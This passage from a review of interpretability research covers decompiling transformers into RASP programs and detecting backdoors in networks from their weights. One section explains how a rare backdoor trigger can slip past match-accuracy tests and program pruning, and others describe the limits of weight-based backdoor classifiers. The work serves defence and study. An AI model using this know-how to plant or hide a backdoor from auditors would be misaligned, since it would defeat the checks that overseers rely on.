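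The second kind, compressed networks, keeps Tracr's attention and MLP blocks but compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, following a proposal by Lindner and colleagues. If $r$ is the compressed stream, each block reads $rW$, computes as usual, and writes its result $y$ back as $yW^{T}$. Only the matrix $W$ needs training. Baker then multiplied $W$ into the weights of each block, so the meta-model received matrices in the same format as before but with the information much more mixed together.

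To train $W$, he used the compiled network as a teacher and minimised

$$L = L_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \lVert h_i(x) - \hat{h}_i(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the output of block $i$ in the compiled network, $\hat{h}_i$ is the output of the same block in the compressed network, and $L_{\text{out}}$ measures the difference between their final outputs. In early trials without $L_{\text{out}}$, the two networks agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. Adding it raised agreement to 97.8 per cent.

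Baker kept a compressed network only if it agreed with its teacher at least 90 per cent of the time and its loss was below 0.05. Agreement alone wasn't enough, because many of the random programs return the same value for every input. A network can easily learn to return that value without carrying out any of the program's steps.

The third kind, which Baker calls natural networks, has the same architecture as the compressed ones, but he started all of the weights at random and trained them all with the same loss. This is still quite different from ordinary training, which scores a network only on its final outputs, however it computes them. Baker's natural networks also had to reproduce the output of every block in the compiled original.

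| Network | Weights set by training | Networks in the data | Tokens correct | Programs with at least 90% of tokens correct | Programs with at least 50% of tokens correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | None | About 900,000 | 73.04% | 13.27% | 95.4% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | Compression matrix | 150,000 | 66.38% | 5.5% | 87% | 0.3% |
| Natural | All | 71,000 | 60.18% | 0.2% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

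Even for compiled networks, the meta-model fully recovered only about 10 per cent of the programs it had trained on.

The meta-model's most common mistakes involved maps. It often left out a map that shared an MLP layer with an `aggregate`. The two can share a layer because Tracr puts operations that don't depend on each other in the same layer, and an `aggregate` in these networks uses an MLP as well as an attention head. The meta-model also sometimes merged several maps into one or labeled a sequence map as a map. It also confused the functions that maps apply, many of which are similar, such as "less than" and "at most".

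Token accuracy is hard to interpret. It can understate performance, because one missing line shifts all the later lines and the scoring counts them as wrong. It can also overstate performance if it includes filler tokens, which are easy to predict once the operation is known. The thesis doesn't report how accurate a meta-model would be if it used only the usual form of the programs and not the weights. This matters because the share of programs with at least half of their tokens correct was nearly as high for natural networks as for compiled ones, while the share with at least 90 per cent correct was 13.27 per cent for compiled networks and 0.2 per cent for natural ones. We would expect this pattern if about half of the tokens were easy to guess.

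The table also doesn't show how much harder realistic weights are to decompile, because the meta-models for those weights had less training data. Each compressed network took about eight minutes to produce, so Baker produced far fewer of them. The meta-models trained on them overfitted, even when he made the meta-models much smaller. He says he isn't sure whether the noisier weights or some flaw in the data caused the lower accuracy.

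Baker considers 60.18 per cent impressive for networks trained from scratch, and takes it to show that transformers repeatedly develop the same basic components from different random starting points. I don't think it shows this, because the training rewarded each network for copying a compiled network's block outputs. Similar components would recur even if transformers didn't tend to develop them on their own.

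### Writing the program one token at a time

Baker's meta-model predicted all the tokens at once, so it couldn't take its own earlier choices into account. He suggested generating them one by one, but didn't have time to try it. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) describes a decompiler that does this. The blog post discussed earlier compared this decompiler's output to assembly code.

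They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them with Tracr. Each program line became four tokens, and each weight matrix became one token. They adapted the architecture of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, into a decompiler in which one half reads the weights and the other half writes the program. They then tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs. In one test, it predicted each token after seeing the correct program up to that point. In the other, it continued from its own previous output, as it would in real use.

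| Output | Shown the correct program so far | Shown its own output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Functionally equivalent to the original | 41% | 73% |

The decompiler did better on two of these measures when it saw its own earlier lines instead of the correct ones, even though this gave it less help. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that seeing its earlier decisions let it act consistently with them. Suppose a program defines two unrelated variables, $a$ and then $b$, but the decompiler predicts $b$ for the first line. If it then sees the correct first line, which defines $a$, it predicts $b$ again for the second. The resulting program defines $b$ twice and never defines $a$. If it sees its own first line instead, it can go on to define $a$, and the program works.

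The paper's abstract reports rates of over 30 per cent for exact reproduction and over 70 per cent for functional equivalence, but these come from different tests. On the same test, the rates were 26 and 73 per cent, so nearly half of all outputs were functionally equivalent to the original but not identical to it.

It's also a coincidence that both decompilers have a headline figure of 73 per cent. Baker's is the share of *tokens* that were correct, and a program with a quarter of its tokens wrong will usually do something else or fail to run. Thurnherr and Riesen's is the share of *programs* that gave the right outputs. The studies share one measure, exact reproduction, on which Baker's decompiler scored 0.4 per cent and Thurnherr and Riesen's scored 26 per cent. Some of that gap may come from the data, since Baker allowed programs of up to 15 lines, and Thurnherr and Riesen excluded programs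 with more than two sequence maps.

### When the right outputs are easy to get

Functional equivalence is a weak test for programs that hardly use their input. Here is one of the sample programs printed in Baker's thesis, rewritten in the notation used earlier, with `c` and `d` standing for constants:

```
v1 = indices - c
v2 = tokens - tokens
v3 = v1 * v1
v4 = v2 or d
v5 = select(indices, v2, true)
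v6 = aggregate(v5, indices)
v7 = select(v3, v6, <)
answer = aggregate(v7, v4)
```

The second line subtracts the tokens from themselves, which always gives 0, and no other line reads the tokens directly, so the answer can depend only on the length of the input. A decompiler could return a much shorter, functionally equivalent program that never reads the tokens, although the compiled network carries out all eight lines.

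Thurnherr and Riesen's data had a similar problem. In a sample of 10,000 of their programs, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5 per cent had duplicate code. So for more than half of the programs, these inputs couldn't distinguish the program from another with different code. A significant share of the programs returned an empty value at every position. The decompiler also appeared to recover more complicated functions, but to judge its 73 per cent score, we would need to know the score of a decompiler that always gave the most common function.

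The 26 per cent figure is better evidence that the decompiler reads the weights, because guessing 20 or more tokens correctly is unlikely. But some of the test programs had probably appeared in training, since a set of 533,000 programs will contain more duplicates than a sample of 10,000. In those cases the decompiler may have matched the network to one from training instead of deriving the program from its weights.

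Requiring a decompiler to reproduce the original program exactly is too strict a test. In one case, the original program and the decompiler's version differed only in the function they applied to a count. One took the absolute value, and the other kept positive numbers and replaced everything else with 0. A count is never negative, so both functions give the same result. Tracr builds the MLP from a table of inputs and outputs, which is the same for both functions. As Thurnherr and Riesen point out, two programs may compile to the same weights, in which case no decompiler could tell which one the programmer wrote.

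A better test for compiled networks would be to compile the recovered program and compare the new weights with the old ones, ignoring differences in the order of heads and dimensions. The program with the other function for counts would pass. The short program that never reads the tokens would fail, because its network would lack most of the original's parts. This test is close to the standard in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024), which requires every step of a proposed algorithm, as well as its output, to match as closely as possible what the network's components compute. That paper also requires the analyst to provide evidence of the match.

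### Using a translator that nobody understands

Nobody can explain how either decompiler works, but this is less of a problem than it sounds. We can check a program against a network without knowing where the program came from, just as we can check a proof that someone found by guessing. We can run both on the same inputs to see whether their outputs match, and compile the program again and compare the result with the original network to see whether their steps match.

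However, it is hard to predict whether the translator will work on a new kind of network without understanding how it works. Atkinson tested what a different meta-model had learned. He trained 60,000 image classifiers, each to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of image, and trained the meta-model to identify that kind from a classifier's weights. Its top prediction was correct 71.3 per cent of the time. He then shuffled the classifiers' neurons without moving their weights to match, which should have made the classifiers' behaviour essentially random. With one layer shuffled, the meta-model still did much better than chance, so it must have relied partly on statistical patterns in the weights that remain after shuffling disrupts the computation.

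A decompiler could take similar shortcuts with Tracr's very regular matrices. It would then score well on compiled networks and fail on others, and testing it only on compiled networks wouldn't reveal the failure.

Atkinson also found that the meta-model improved when he added correctly reordered copies of each classifier, up to 400 per original. Its top ten guesses included the right kind in 86.2 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent before. Baker had hoped to enlarge his data this way, but he knew of no method for reordering a transformer's weights and didn't have time to develop one.

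### Size, readability and realistic weights

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. At the same ratio, a language model with a billion parameters would need a decompiler with a trillion. They conclude that the method can't be applied to large modern models unless the ratio falls a great deal.

They also say it would be wrong to call the recovered programs human-readable, since a person can need several minutes to work out what even 5 to 12 lines of RASP do. I suspect this is partly because the programs are random. The eight-line program above is hard to follow because nobody wrote it for a purpose, whereas the three-line program that computes the fraction of x's is fairly easy. But a program recovered from a large model would be vastly longer, and nobody would have written it for a purpose either.

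The task would be easier if the decompiler didn't have to produce a program. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest training it to detect particular features, such as backdoors, as Langosco and colleagues did with their classifier. The output would be much easier to read, but it would no longer describe the computation.

The main limitation of testing on compiled networks is that their weights differ from trained ones. Tracr reserves dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, even in layers that don't use it. Lindner and colleagues expect compiled networks always to be simpler than real ones, so a method that works on a compiled network may not work on a trained one. They add that some interpretability methods might depend on features that only real networks have, so a method that fails on a compiled network might still work on a trained one.

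Researchers have since put known programs into less tidy networks. Sun and Toneva describe a 2024 collection of 86 RASP programs with matching transformers. Its creators trained the transformers so that interventions would have the same effects as in the compiled originals. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes a way to train a compiled algorithm into an existing language model, placing a known program among ordinary weights. These networks would be a harder and more informative test for a decompiler than Tracr's direct output.

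Researchers can also change how the network learns. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Friedman and colleagues trained a restricted type of transformer that can be converted directly into a readable program. Nobody chooses the program in advance, but the restrictions guarantee that one exists. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues look for programs in small transformers trained without these restrictions.

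## Extracting programs from ordinarily trained networks

Transformers trained on short inputs sometimes handle inputs several times longer and sometimes fail completely. They tend to succeed on tasks that a short RASP program can solve, which suggests that the successful networks have learned something like that program. Compiling a program with Tracr can't test this, because it shows only that a transformer could run the program, not that training would produce it. Huang and colleagues therefore tried to extract programs from trained weights.

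The networks were small GPT-2-type transformers with one, two or four layers, trained on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, and the network had to predict at each point which symbols could come next. Training inputs had at most 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. Nobody had built a program into these networks. The method works directly on the weights, so it doesn't use a meta-model.

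### Rewriting the network as a program

At the start of a transformer, each vector in the residual stream is a sum of two parts. Let $t_i$ be a list with a 1 for the token at position $i$ and 0 for every other token, and let $p_i$ mark the position in the same way. The vector is then $x_i = E\,t_i + P\,p_i$, where $E$ and $P$ are learned matrices. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying two such sums, and we can multiply out the brackets:

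$$x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j = t_i^{T}(E^{T}W_{QK}E)\,t_j + t_i^{T}(E^{T}W_{QK}P)\,p_j + p_i^{T}(P^{T}W_{QK}E)\,t_j + p_i^{T}(P^{T}W_{QK}P)\,p_j$$

The rows and columns of each matrix in brackets stand for tokens or positions, which makes the matrix much easier to read than the original weights. For example, the entries of $E^{T}W_{QK}E$ show how strongly each token attends to each other token.

Each of the four terms becomes a `select` line in D-RASP, a version of RASP that Huang and colleagues designed for this purpose. The head's output splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions, which become two `aggregate` lines. The same translation applies to later layers, using all the variables defined so far. An MLP becomes an elementwise operation, and the program's last lines turn the variables into a score for each possible next token.

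This works only if nothing between the layers mixes the terms. Layer normalisation mixes them because it divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which depends on all the terms. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing this division with a fixed scaling has a negligible effect on the network's behaviour. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the program and the transformer give the same output for every input.

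The resulting program can be very long, because every head creates a new version of every existing variable and compares every pair of variables. One of the networks finds the most frequent character in a string and has four layers with four heads each. In its translation, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000. Each of the four heads in the last layer compares 2,000 variables with 2,000 others, and these comparisons take up 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines. The translation of a one-layer network for the same task has 56 lines.

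### Pruning the program

Huang and colleagues prune the long program in stages, without ever writing it out in full. They start with whole connections between heads and MLPs and end with single terms in the attention scores. Each connection gets a gate, and closing the gate replaces the signal with a constant that doesn't depend on the input. Closing a gate is a causal intervention, and if it barely changes the output, the connection wasn't needed.

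A training procedure adjusts all the gates together to keep the output close to the original network's while leaving as few gates open as possible. Changing the balance between these goals produces a range of programs, from long and accurate to short and rough. The researchers count decompilation as successful if some program gives the same prediction as the network on at least 90 per cent of randomly sampled inputs, and they pick the shortest such program. The predictions must agree at every scored position, so one differing token makes a whole sequence a mismatch.

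The remaining lines still contained learned matrices. The researchers tried to replace each one with a simple primitive from a library, such as "same token", "previous position" or "all positions equally". Primitives replaced 34 per cent of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30 per cent of the output projections and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. People had to interpret the rest from pictures of the matrices or from sample inputs and outputs.

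### Two of the extracted programs

The program for the most frequent character has three lines after pruning, whether it comes from the one-layer or the four-layer network. In simplified notation:

```
freqs  = aggregate(everywhere, tokens)
scores = freqs, ignoring special markers
answer = softmax(scores)
```

Suppose the input is "abbcb" with a marker at each end. At the final marker, `freqs` is 3/7 for "b" and 1/7 for "a", "c" and each of the two markers. The network uses these shares directly as scores, so it outputs "b". Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer networks from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different arrangements of parts, but all ten networks yielded the same program, because the program doesn't specify which head does the averaging.

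The copying program comes from a two-layer network that reads a list of distinct numbers and repeats it:

```
prev_pos   = select(indices, indices, key == query - 1)
prev_token = aggregate(prev_pos, tokens)
match      = select(prev_token, tokens, ==)
next_token = aggregate(match, tokens)
answer     = next_token, or the end marker if there is none
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has already copied 14 and 23. The first two lines record the previous token at every position. The current token is 23, so `match` picks out the position where `prev_token` is 23. That position holds 6, which is the next number to copy. This is the induction head described earlier. An automatic method found it and wrote it as code that works for lists of any length.

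Networks can also behave almost identically while running different programs. One network was trained on a harder copying task, in which single tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not. At one point in training, it matched the current token and the previous token separately and added the two results. By the end, its MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, and the network matched those combinations instead. It copied almost perfectly at both points, so the change would have been hard to detect from its outputs.

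### Results

For eight of the algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues obtained networks that still worked on the longer inputs, and the method extracted a program for all eight. It failed on the other three, which were binary addition, copying strings with many repeats, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. Networks for 14 of the formal languages generalised to longer inputs, and the method succeeded on nine of these languages. It failed on the three languages whose networks did not generalise.

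Some of the nine successes were easy. The program for strings made only of 1s is a constant, and two others use only the current symbol.

The table shows how often some of the programs agreed with their networks before and after the researchers inserted primitives and simplified the remaining matrices.

| Task | Lines | Match after pruning | Match after final simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character, four-layer network | 3 | 98% | 100% |
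| Copying distinct numbers | 7 | 92% | 94% |
| Sorting | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| Counting from one number to another, two-layer network | 11 | 94% | 86% |
| Three interleaved majority counts, four-layer network | 7 | 97% | 97% |
| Three interleaved majority counts, two-layer network | About 20 | 92% | 80% |

Two of the final programs fall below the 90 per cent threshold, although the pruned versions had passed it. For both tasks, a different network gave a program that stayed above the threshold.

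### Exact programs and readable ones

The program with 16 million lines shows that writing a network as a program is not enough to explain it. Its lines correspond to pieces of the network, and it predicts the effects of interventions, but nobody could read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi deny that a complete record of the arithmetic is a good explanation, and this program is not much more illuminating than such a record.

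Even this program isn't exact, because fixed scaling is only an approximation in a real network. The count of 16,201,616 lines also includes an approximate step that splits each MLP into separate pieces. Without that step, the program would have 331,700 lines by Huang and colleagues' line-counting formula.

The three-line program is easy to understand, but it describes the network only approximately. On inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, the one-layer network named the wrong character 1.6 per cent of the time. The extracted program almost never makes a mistake on this task, so it can't explain the network's errors. In the last stage of simplification, if no primitive fits a matrix, the researchers train its entries further on the task, provided that agreement with the network doesn't fall too far. This could make a program better at the task without making it a better description of the network.

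The number of lines can also be misleading. The program that combines three neighbouring tokens has nine lines, but one contains a matrix with a row and a column for every combination. Sixteen ordinary symbols give 4,096 combinations, so the matrix has almost 17 million entries. The line is readable only because the entries follow a simple pattern that a person can put into words.

### What a 90 per cent match leaves out

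For the five-letter network, a plain majority count without the "bb" exception matches 96.9 per cent of the outputs, so it would pass the test. Pruning would also tend to remove the exception, because doing so eliminates the two heads that fetch the first two letters and the flag that the MLP computes from them. The extracted program would probably be the three-line one for the most frequent character, and someone who relied on it would conclude that the network has no hidden behaviour.

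A threshold of 99 per cent would catch this exception but not a rarer one. If strings used the whole alphabet and the trigger were a particular five-letter sequence at the start, about one random string in 12 million would contain it. A program without the backdoor would then match the network on every input in any sample of ordinary size. Match accuracy on random inputs is a reasonable measure of how well a program describes typical behaviour, but nearly useless for ruling out a backdoor.

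Pruning removes the exception, so the long, unpruned program would still contain it. An investigator could in principle search the deleted lines for terms that are usually negligible but occasionally large, though with millions of lines this would be a separate research project.

### What it means when no program is found

Huang and colleagues think networks that can't handle longer inputs probably rely on heuristics that have no short program, so they don't regard the failures on these networks as a weakness of the method. They accept that the method can also miss an existing program, for example when a fixed scaling can't replace layer normalisation, but they think this is uncommon. Aleksandra Bakalova, one of the study's two lead authors, goes further in a plain-language account of the work, writing that models which don't generalise to longer inputs "cannot be decompiled".

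The detailed results don't support such a strict rule. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points. In the harder copying task, all ten networks generalised, but the method decompiled only seven. In the task with three interleaved majority counts, none generalised, but the method decompiled two. Some of these networks may have narrowly missed a cut-off, since the study also used 90 per cent accuracy to decide whether a network had generalised.

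The formal languages provide a clearer counterexample. One set consists of correctly nested brackets up to a maximum depth. The method found programs for depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for depth 3, although the depth-3 network was 100 per cent accurate at every length tested. The program for depth 4 allows another opening bracket only while fewer than four are unclosed. Changing "four" to "three" gives a correct program for depth 3. So the method can't have failed because no program exists for the task, though this doesn't prove that the network runs that program.

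Another failure fits the researchers' interpretation better. It involved a language of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 must be 0. Theory predicts that C-RASP, a closely related version of RASP, has no program for this language. The network scored 100 per cent on it too, but Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings may have been too easy.

They also tested whether layer normalisation was the only obstacle. When they left it in place, most of the networks on which the method had failed still needed a large share of their connections to reproduce their own behaviour. This is evidence that the mechanisms are complicated, but it isn't conclusive, because each gate controls a whole connection or path. If a network spread one simple variable over many heads, all of those heads would have to stay, and a short algorithm would look like a long program.

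Whether decompilation succeeds also depends on which inputs the program has to cover. Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but much worse on the longest ones, and the program originally had to reproduce their erratic answers to long inputs too. When the researchers required agreement only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, the method failed even on the inputs the networks handled perfectly.

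The study is good evidence that networks that generalise are easier to decompile on average. But when the method fails on a particular network, we can't infer that the network has no short program.

### Analysing modular addition by hand

Before automatic methods, researchers extracted algorithms from trained networks by hand. The best-known example is a transformer that learned to do modular addition with Fourier transforms. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) say they "fully reverse engineer" it. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network had one layer and added numbers modulo 113.

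The algorithm treats the numbers like hours on a clock with 113 hours. As Millière and Buckner describe it, the network turns each number into a rotation around a circle and then combines the two rotations using trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b).$$

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives the final result as $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which the network computes for every possible answer $c$ and a fixed set of frequencies $\omega$. If $\omega$ is a whole number of turns divided by 113, the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder. At the lowest frequency, the nearest wrong answers still score 0.998. Adding the results for several frequencies widens the gap.

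This formula also helped explain grokking, the network's seemingly sudden move from memorising its training examples to generalising. Nanda and colleagues used measures based on the formula to show that the general algorithm had been growing gradually before the network's performance suddenly improved. The improvement came when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. An explanation is more convincing when researchers can use it to discover something new about training than when it only matches the finished network's outputs.

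However, an analysis of one network may not apply to the next. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms in transformers trained on modular addition, the "Clock" and a less familiar one called the "Pizza". Automatic simplification may also be limited for such networks, because the primitives that Huang and colleagues use include diagonals and regular spacings but no waves. Even if their method kept the right matrices, a person would still have to recognise the pattern.

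### Programs from recurrent networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole process for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. Its method, MIPS, uses an integer autoencoder to convert the network into a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. MIPS then searches for a formula that reproduces the table and writes it as Python.

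For example, a network that tracks whether it has seen an odd number of 1s needs only two states. The table has four entries, and the formula is "change state if the input is 1". None of the transformers in the 2026 study learned to track this reliably on longer inputs, so architecture can affect whether there is a simple program to extract.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs for the same tasks, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are weak evidence of how MIPS would compare with current ones.

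MIPS is meant to find a program that solves the task, and training a network is a step towards that. If the program solved the task better than the network, that would be an improvement for program synthesis but a defect in an explanation of the network.

### Networks trained to be convertible into code

Researchers can also restrict a network before training so that it can be converted into a program afterwards. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) does this for transformers. In this design, the residual stream consists of separate named variables, and each MLP acts as a lookup table. Some attention heads copy a value from one selected position, and others add up values from all matching positions. Training starts with a mixture of the options for each part of the network and gradually sharpens it until one option remains. A fixed procedure then converts the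 network into Python.

This design avoids the approximations that pruning introduces, but its restrictions can reduce accuracy. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested it on nine tasks in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*. At one point in training, a network for addition got every answer digit right in 90.5 per cent of problems while its choices were still mixtures of options. The program extracted at that point got every digit right in only 14.2 per cent.

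The original design has at least two successors, one by Lai-Dang, Kang and Son from 2025 and another by Zhang and colleagues from 2026, both cited by Huang and colleagues. Lee and colleagues' own implementation of the 2025 version averaged 65.0 per cent of tokens correct on one task, compared with 81.8 per cent for the original design. The difference may partly reflect how they implemented it.

The main advantage of an exact program is that researchers can inspect rare errors in it. Lee and colleagues trained a network to state how often each value in a list occurs, and the program extracted from it was right on every list in a random test sample. A search for counterexamples then found an error on a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program counts the 4s correctly but can only output labels from one to six, because no training example had required a seven.

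They also ran a similar network on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven values. It was wrong on 42, or about one in 8,000. After the researchers added examples with higher counts and retrained from five random starting points, all five networks were right on every list. A method that accepts a 90 per cent match could have produced a program that doesn't make these errors, and readers of the program would not have known that the network made them.

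But an exact program can still be too long to understand. In another task, the network has to list the values in order of how often they occur. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program gives 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to the scores for second place. Without the count of 4s, 3 scores 15.894 and 4 scores 15.797. The program counts the 4s correctly, but its weights for this count lower the score of 3 by 8.584 and the score of 4 by only 1.445, so it puts 4 in second place as well as first. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. The researchers could explain individual mistakes like this one, but they did not work out the full ranking algorithm.

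## Classifiers that read weights and report a backdoor

Classifying a network's weights is much easier than decompiling them. The classifier outputs a single word, which a researcher can immediately mark right or wrong. Researchers had such classifiers working several years before Baker trained his decompiler, and some are very accurate. But the label's reliability and its value as an explanation both depend on what in the weights the classifier responds to, which accuracy doesn't reveal.

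### Training on thousands of example networks

The usual design goes back at least to *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), where "trojan" means backdoor. As with Baker's decompiler, researchers first make practice networks for which they know the right answer, here a label $b_i$ recording whether network $f_i$ has a backdoor. A function $\mathcal{F}$ turns each network into a list of numbers, and a classifier learns to predict $b_i$ from $\mathcal{F}(f_i)$. For a weight classifier, $\mathcal{F}$ returns the weights or numbers calculated from them.

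This procedure does not define what a backdoor is, so the classifier can use any difference between the two groups of networks, including differences caused by how the researchers made them.

Even crude classifiers worked early on. *MLDS* (2021) reports an experiment with five simple tasks, using 800 clean and 800 backdoored networks per task for training. Standard two-class classifiers were highly accurate at telling the two kinds of network apart on four of the tasks, but the result on the fifth remained unexplained.

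The meta-model that Langosco and colleagues trained took as input the weights of networks that classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It was more than 99 per cent accurate for the kinds of trigger it had been trained on, but the researchers claim only "some success" for other backdoors. The weaker result matters more for security, because an attacker has no reason to choose a kind of trigger that the defender trained on.

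### How well a linear classifier does

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether something much simpler than a meta-model would be enough. Their classifier computes

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot T + c)}},$$

where $T$ lists a network's weights, $w$ and $c$ are constants learned from the practice networks, and $\hat{y}$ is the estimated probability of a backdoor. Each weight raises or lowers the sum $w \cdot T + c$ by an amount that doesn't depend on any other weight. In a network's own computation, weights in one layer act on the results of weights in earlier layers. A linear classifier can't represent that, even if it reads every weight involved.

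Large networks have too many weights for this to work directly, so Huster and colleagues first select the 25 weight matrices that best separate the two groups and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. If all the networks started as copies of one pretrained model, they subtract that model's weights, which leaves only the changes. They also divide the weights in each matrix by their standard deviation.

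Some versions then sort the weights in each matrix by size. Neurons can appear in any order, so the weight in a given position may serve a different function in every network. Sorting removes this noise, but it also discards all information about which neurons the weights connect.

They tested the method on TrojAI, an IARPA programme that has set a long series of detection competitions. IARPA is a research agency of the US intelligence community. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

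| Round and type of network | Main version | Sorted weights, nothing subtracted or rescaled | Best rival entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

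Five good results out of six are impressive because Huster and colleagues used the same method throughout, while rivals generally tailored their entries to each round. In round 13, the organisers gave the test networks different triggers and a different distribution from the training networks, and the linear classifier did little better than guessing. The only entry that scored above 0.8 used trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the network misbehave.

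### What the simple classifiers respond to

Huster and colleagues found that the overall sizes of the weights overlapped almost completely between image classifiers with and without a backdoor. We might expect larger weights in a network with a backdoor, because it has to react strongly to a small trigger, but a threshold on overall size was right only half the time. A classifier that received the size of every matrix separately was right 64 per cent of the time. The sizes therefore contained some information about the backdoor, though Huster and colleagues admit that they have no strong explanation for this.

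Classifiers could often detect a backdoor from sorted lists of each layer's weights, even though nobody could reconstruct what a layer computes from such a list. In a separate 2022 competition, whose networks all started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC for detecting backdoors from 0.54 to 0.87 on networks that classify handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on networks that classify traffic signs.

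So the cue is probably a side effect of the training that put the backdoor there, and it isn't specific to one trigger. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to classify pictures of clothing, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. A sorted classifier trained on networks with only one of these triggers recognised networks with the other, with an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00. But the same team had made both groups, so the classifier may have relied on something common to how they poisoned the networks. The Round 13 results suggest that such a cue doesn't always carry over.

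The arrangement of the weights also contains useful information. When networks share a pretrained starting point, sorting the weights tends to make detection slightly worse, and for one type of image network it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which a meta-model that read unsorted weights scored 0.80, while one that read histograms of the weights scored 0.67. The first meta-model may have detected some of the networks' structure, or it may only have used richer statistics.

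Size is another obstacle. Among question-answering models, Huster and colleagues found backdoors harder to detect in RoBERTa than in DistilBERT and Electra, which are less complex. This fits a conjecture that a network with spare capacity can learn a backdoor without changing its other weights much. Reese and colleagues likewise report that weight analysis works best on small models and gets worse on large, complex ones.

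### Scrambling a network to test its reader

Atkinson's shuffling experiment, described in the discussion of decompilers, measures how much a model that reads weights depends on their arrangement. However, his meta-model identified the kind of image a classifier recognised and didn't look for backdoors.

Atkinson made each classifier by copying a pretrained network with 1.2 million weights, resetting 400,000 of them and retraining. He hoped the shared starting point would make the new weights statistically similar whatever each classifier learned, so that the meta-model couldn't succeed by relying on superficial differences alone.

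A network with two hidden neurons can illustrate the test. One neuron has incoming weights (2, −1) and an outgoing weight of 3. The other has incoming weights (0, 4) and an outgoing weight of −5. On the input (1, 1), the neurons compute 1 and 4, and the output is 3 × 1 − 5 × 4 = −17. If we swap the neurons together with all their weights, the output is still −17. If we swap only the incoming weights, it becomes 3 × 4 − 5 × 1 = 7. Each layer still contains the same weights, so their mean, spread and histogram haven't changed, but the network computes a different function.

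Atkinson did the same to whole layers of the image classifiers, which should have made their behaviour essentially random. A meta-model's accuracy would then have fallen to chance if it tracked what the network does, and stayed the same if it used only statistics of individual layers.

The meta-model still beat chance after he shuffled one layer, but its accuracy fell, and it fell further as he shuffled more layers. The meta-model was therefore sensitive to more than layer-wise statistics, but it didn't track behaviour faithfully.

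The drop is some evidence that the meta-model represents what the layers jointly compute, but shuffling also destroys correlations between neighbouring layers, and the meta-model could be relying on those instead.

Atkinson also tested the meta-model on networks that recognised two kinds of image instead of one, and this small change made it much less accurate. Its ten best guesses included at least one of the two kinds in 56.0 per cent of cases, compared with 2.0 per cent by chance, but included both in only 8.1 per cent.

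The shuffling test could be applied to backdoor detectors. A researcher would shuffle a backdoored network's weights until the trigger no longer worked, then check whether the detector's label changed. Linear classifiers that use only sorted weights would fail this test, because shuffling doesn't change their input. They would still label the network as backdoored, even though it could no longer perform its original task or respond to the trigger.

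Some short labels are more informative. In a preliminary experiment, Atkinson trained small recurrent networks to accept either any string of a's or only strings with an even number of them. A meta-model learned to tell the two groups apart, but it needed more than 100,000 example networks to do this well. Unlike "backdoored", the label "even number of a's" lets us predict the network's answer to every string, but it doesn't explain how the network determines whether the number is even.

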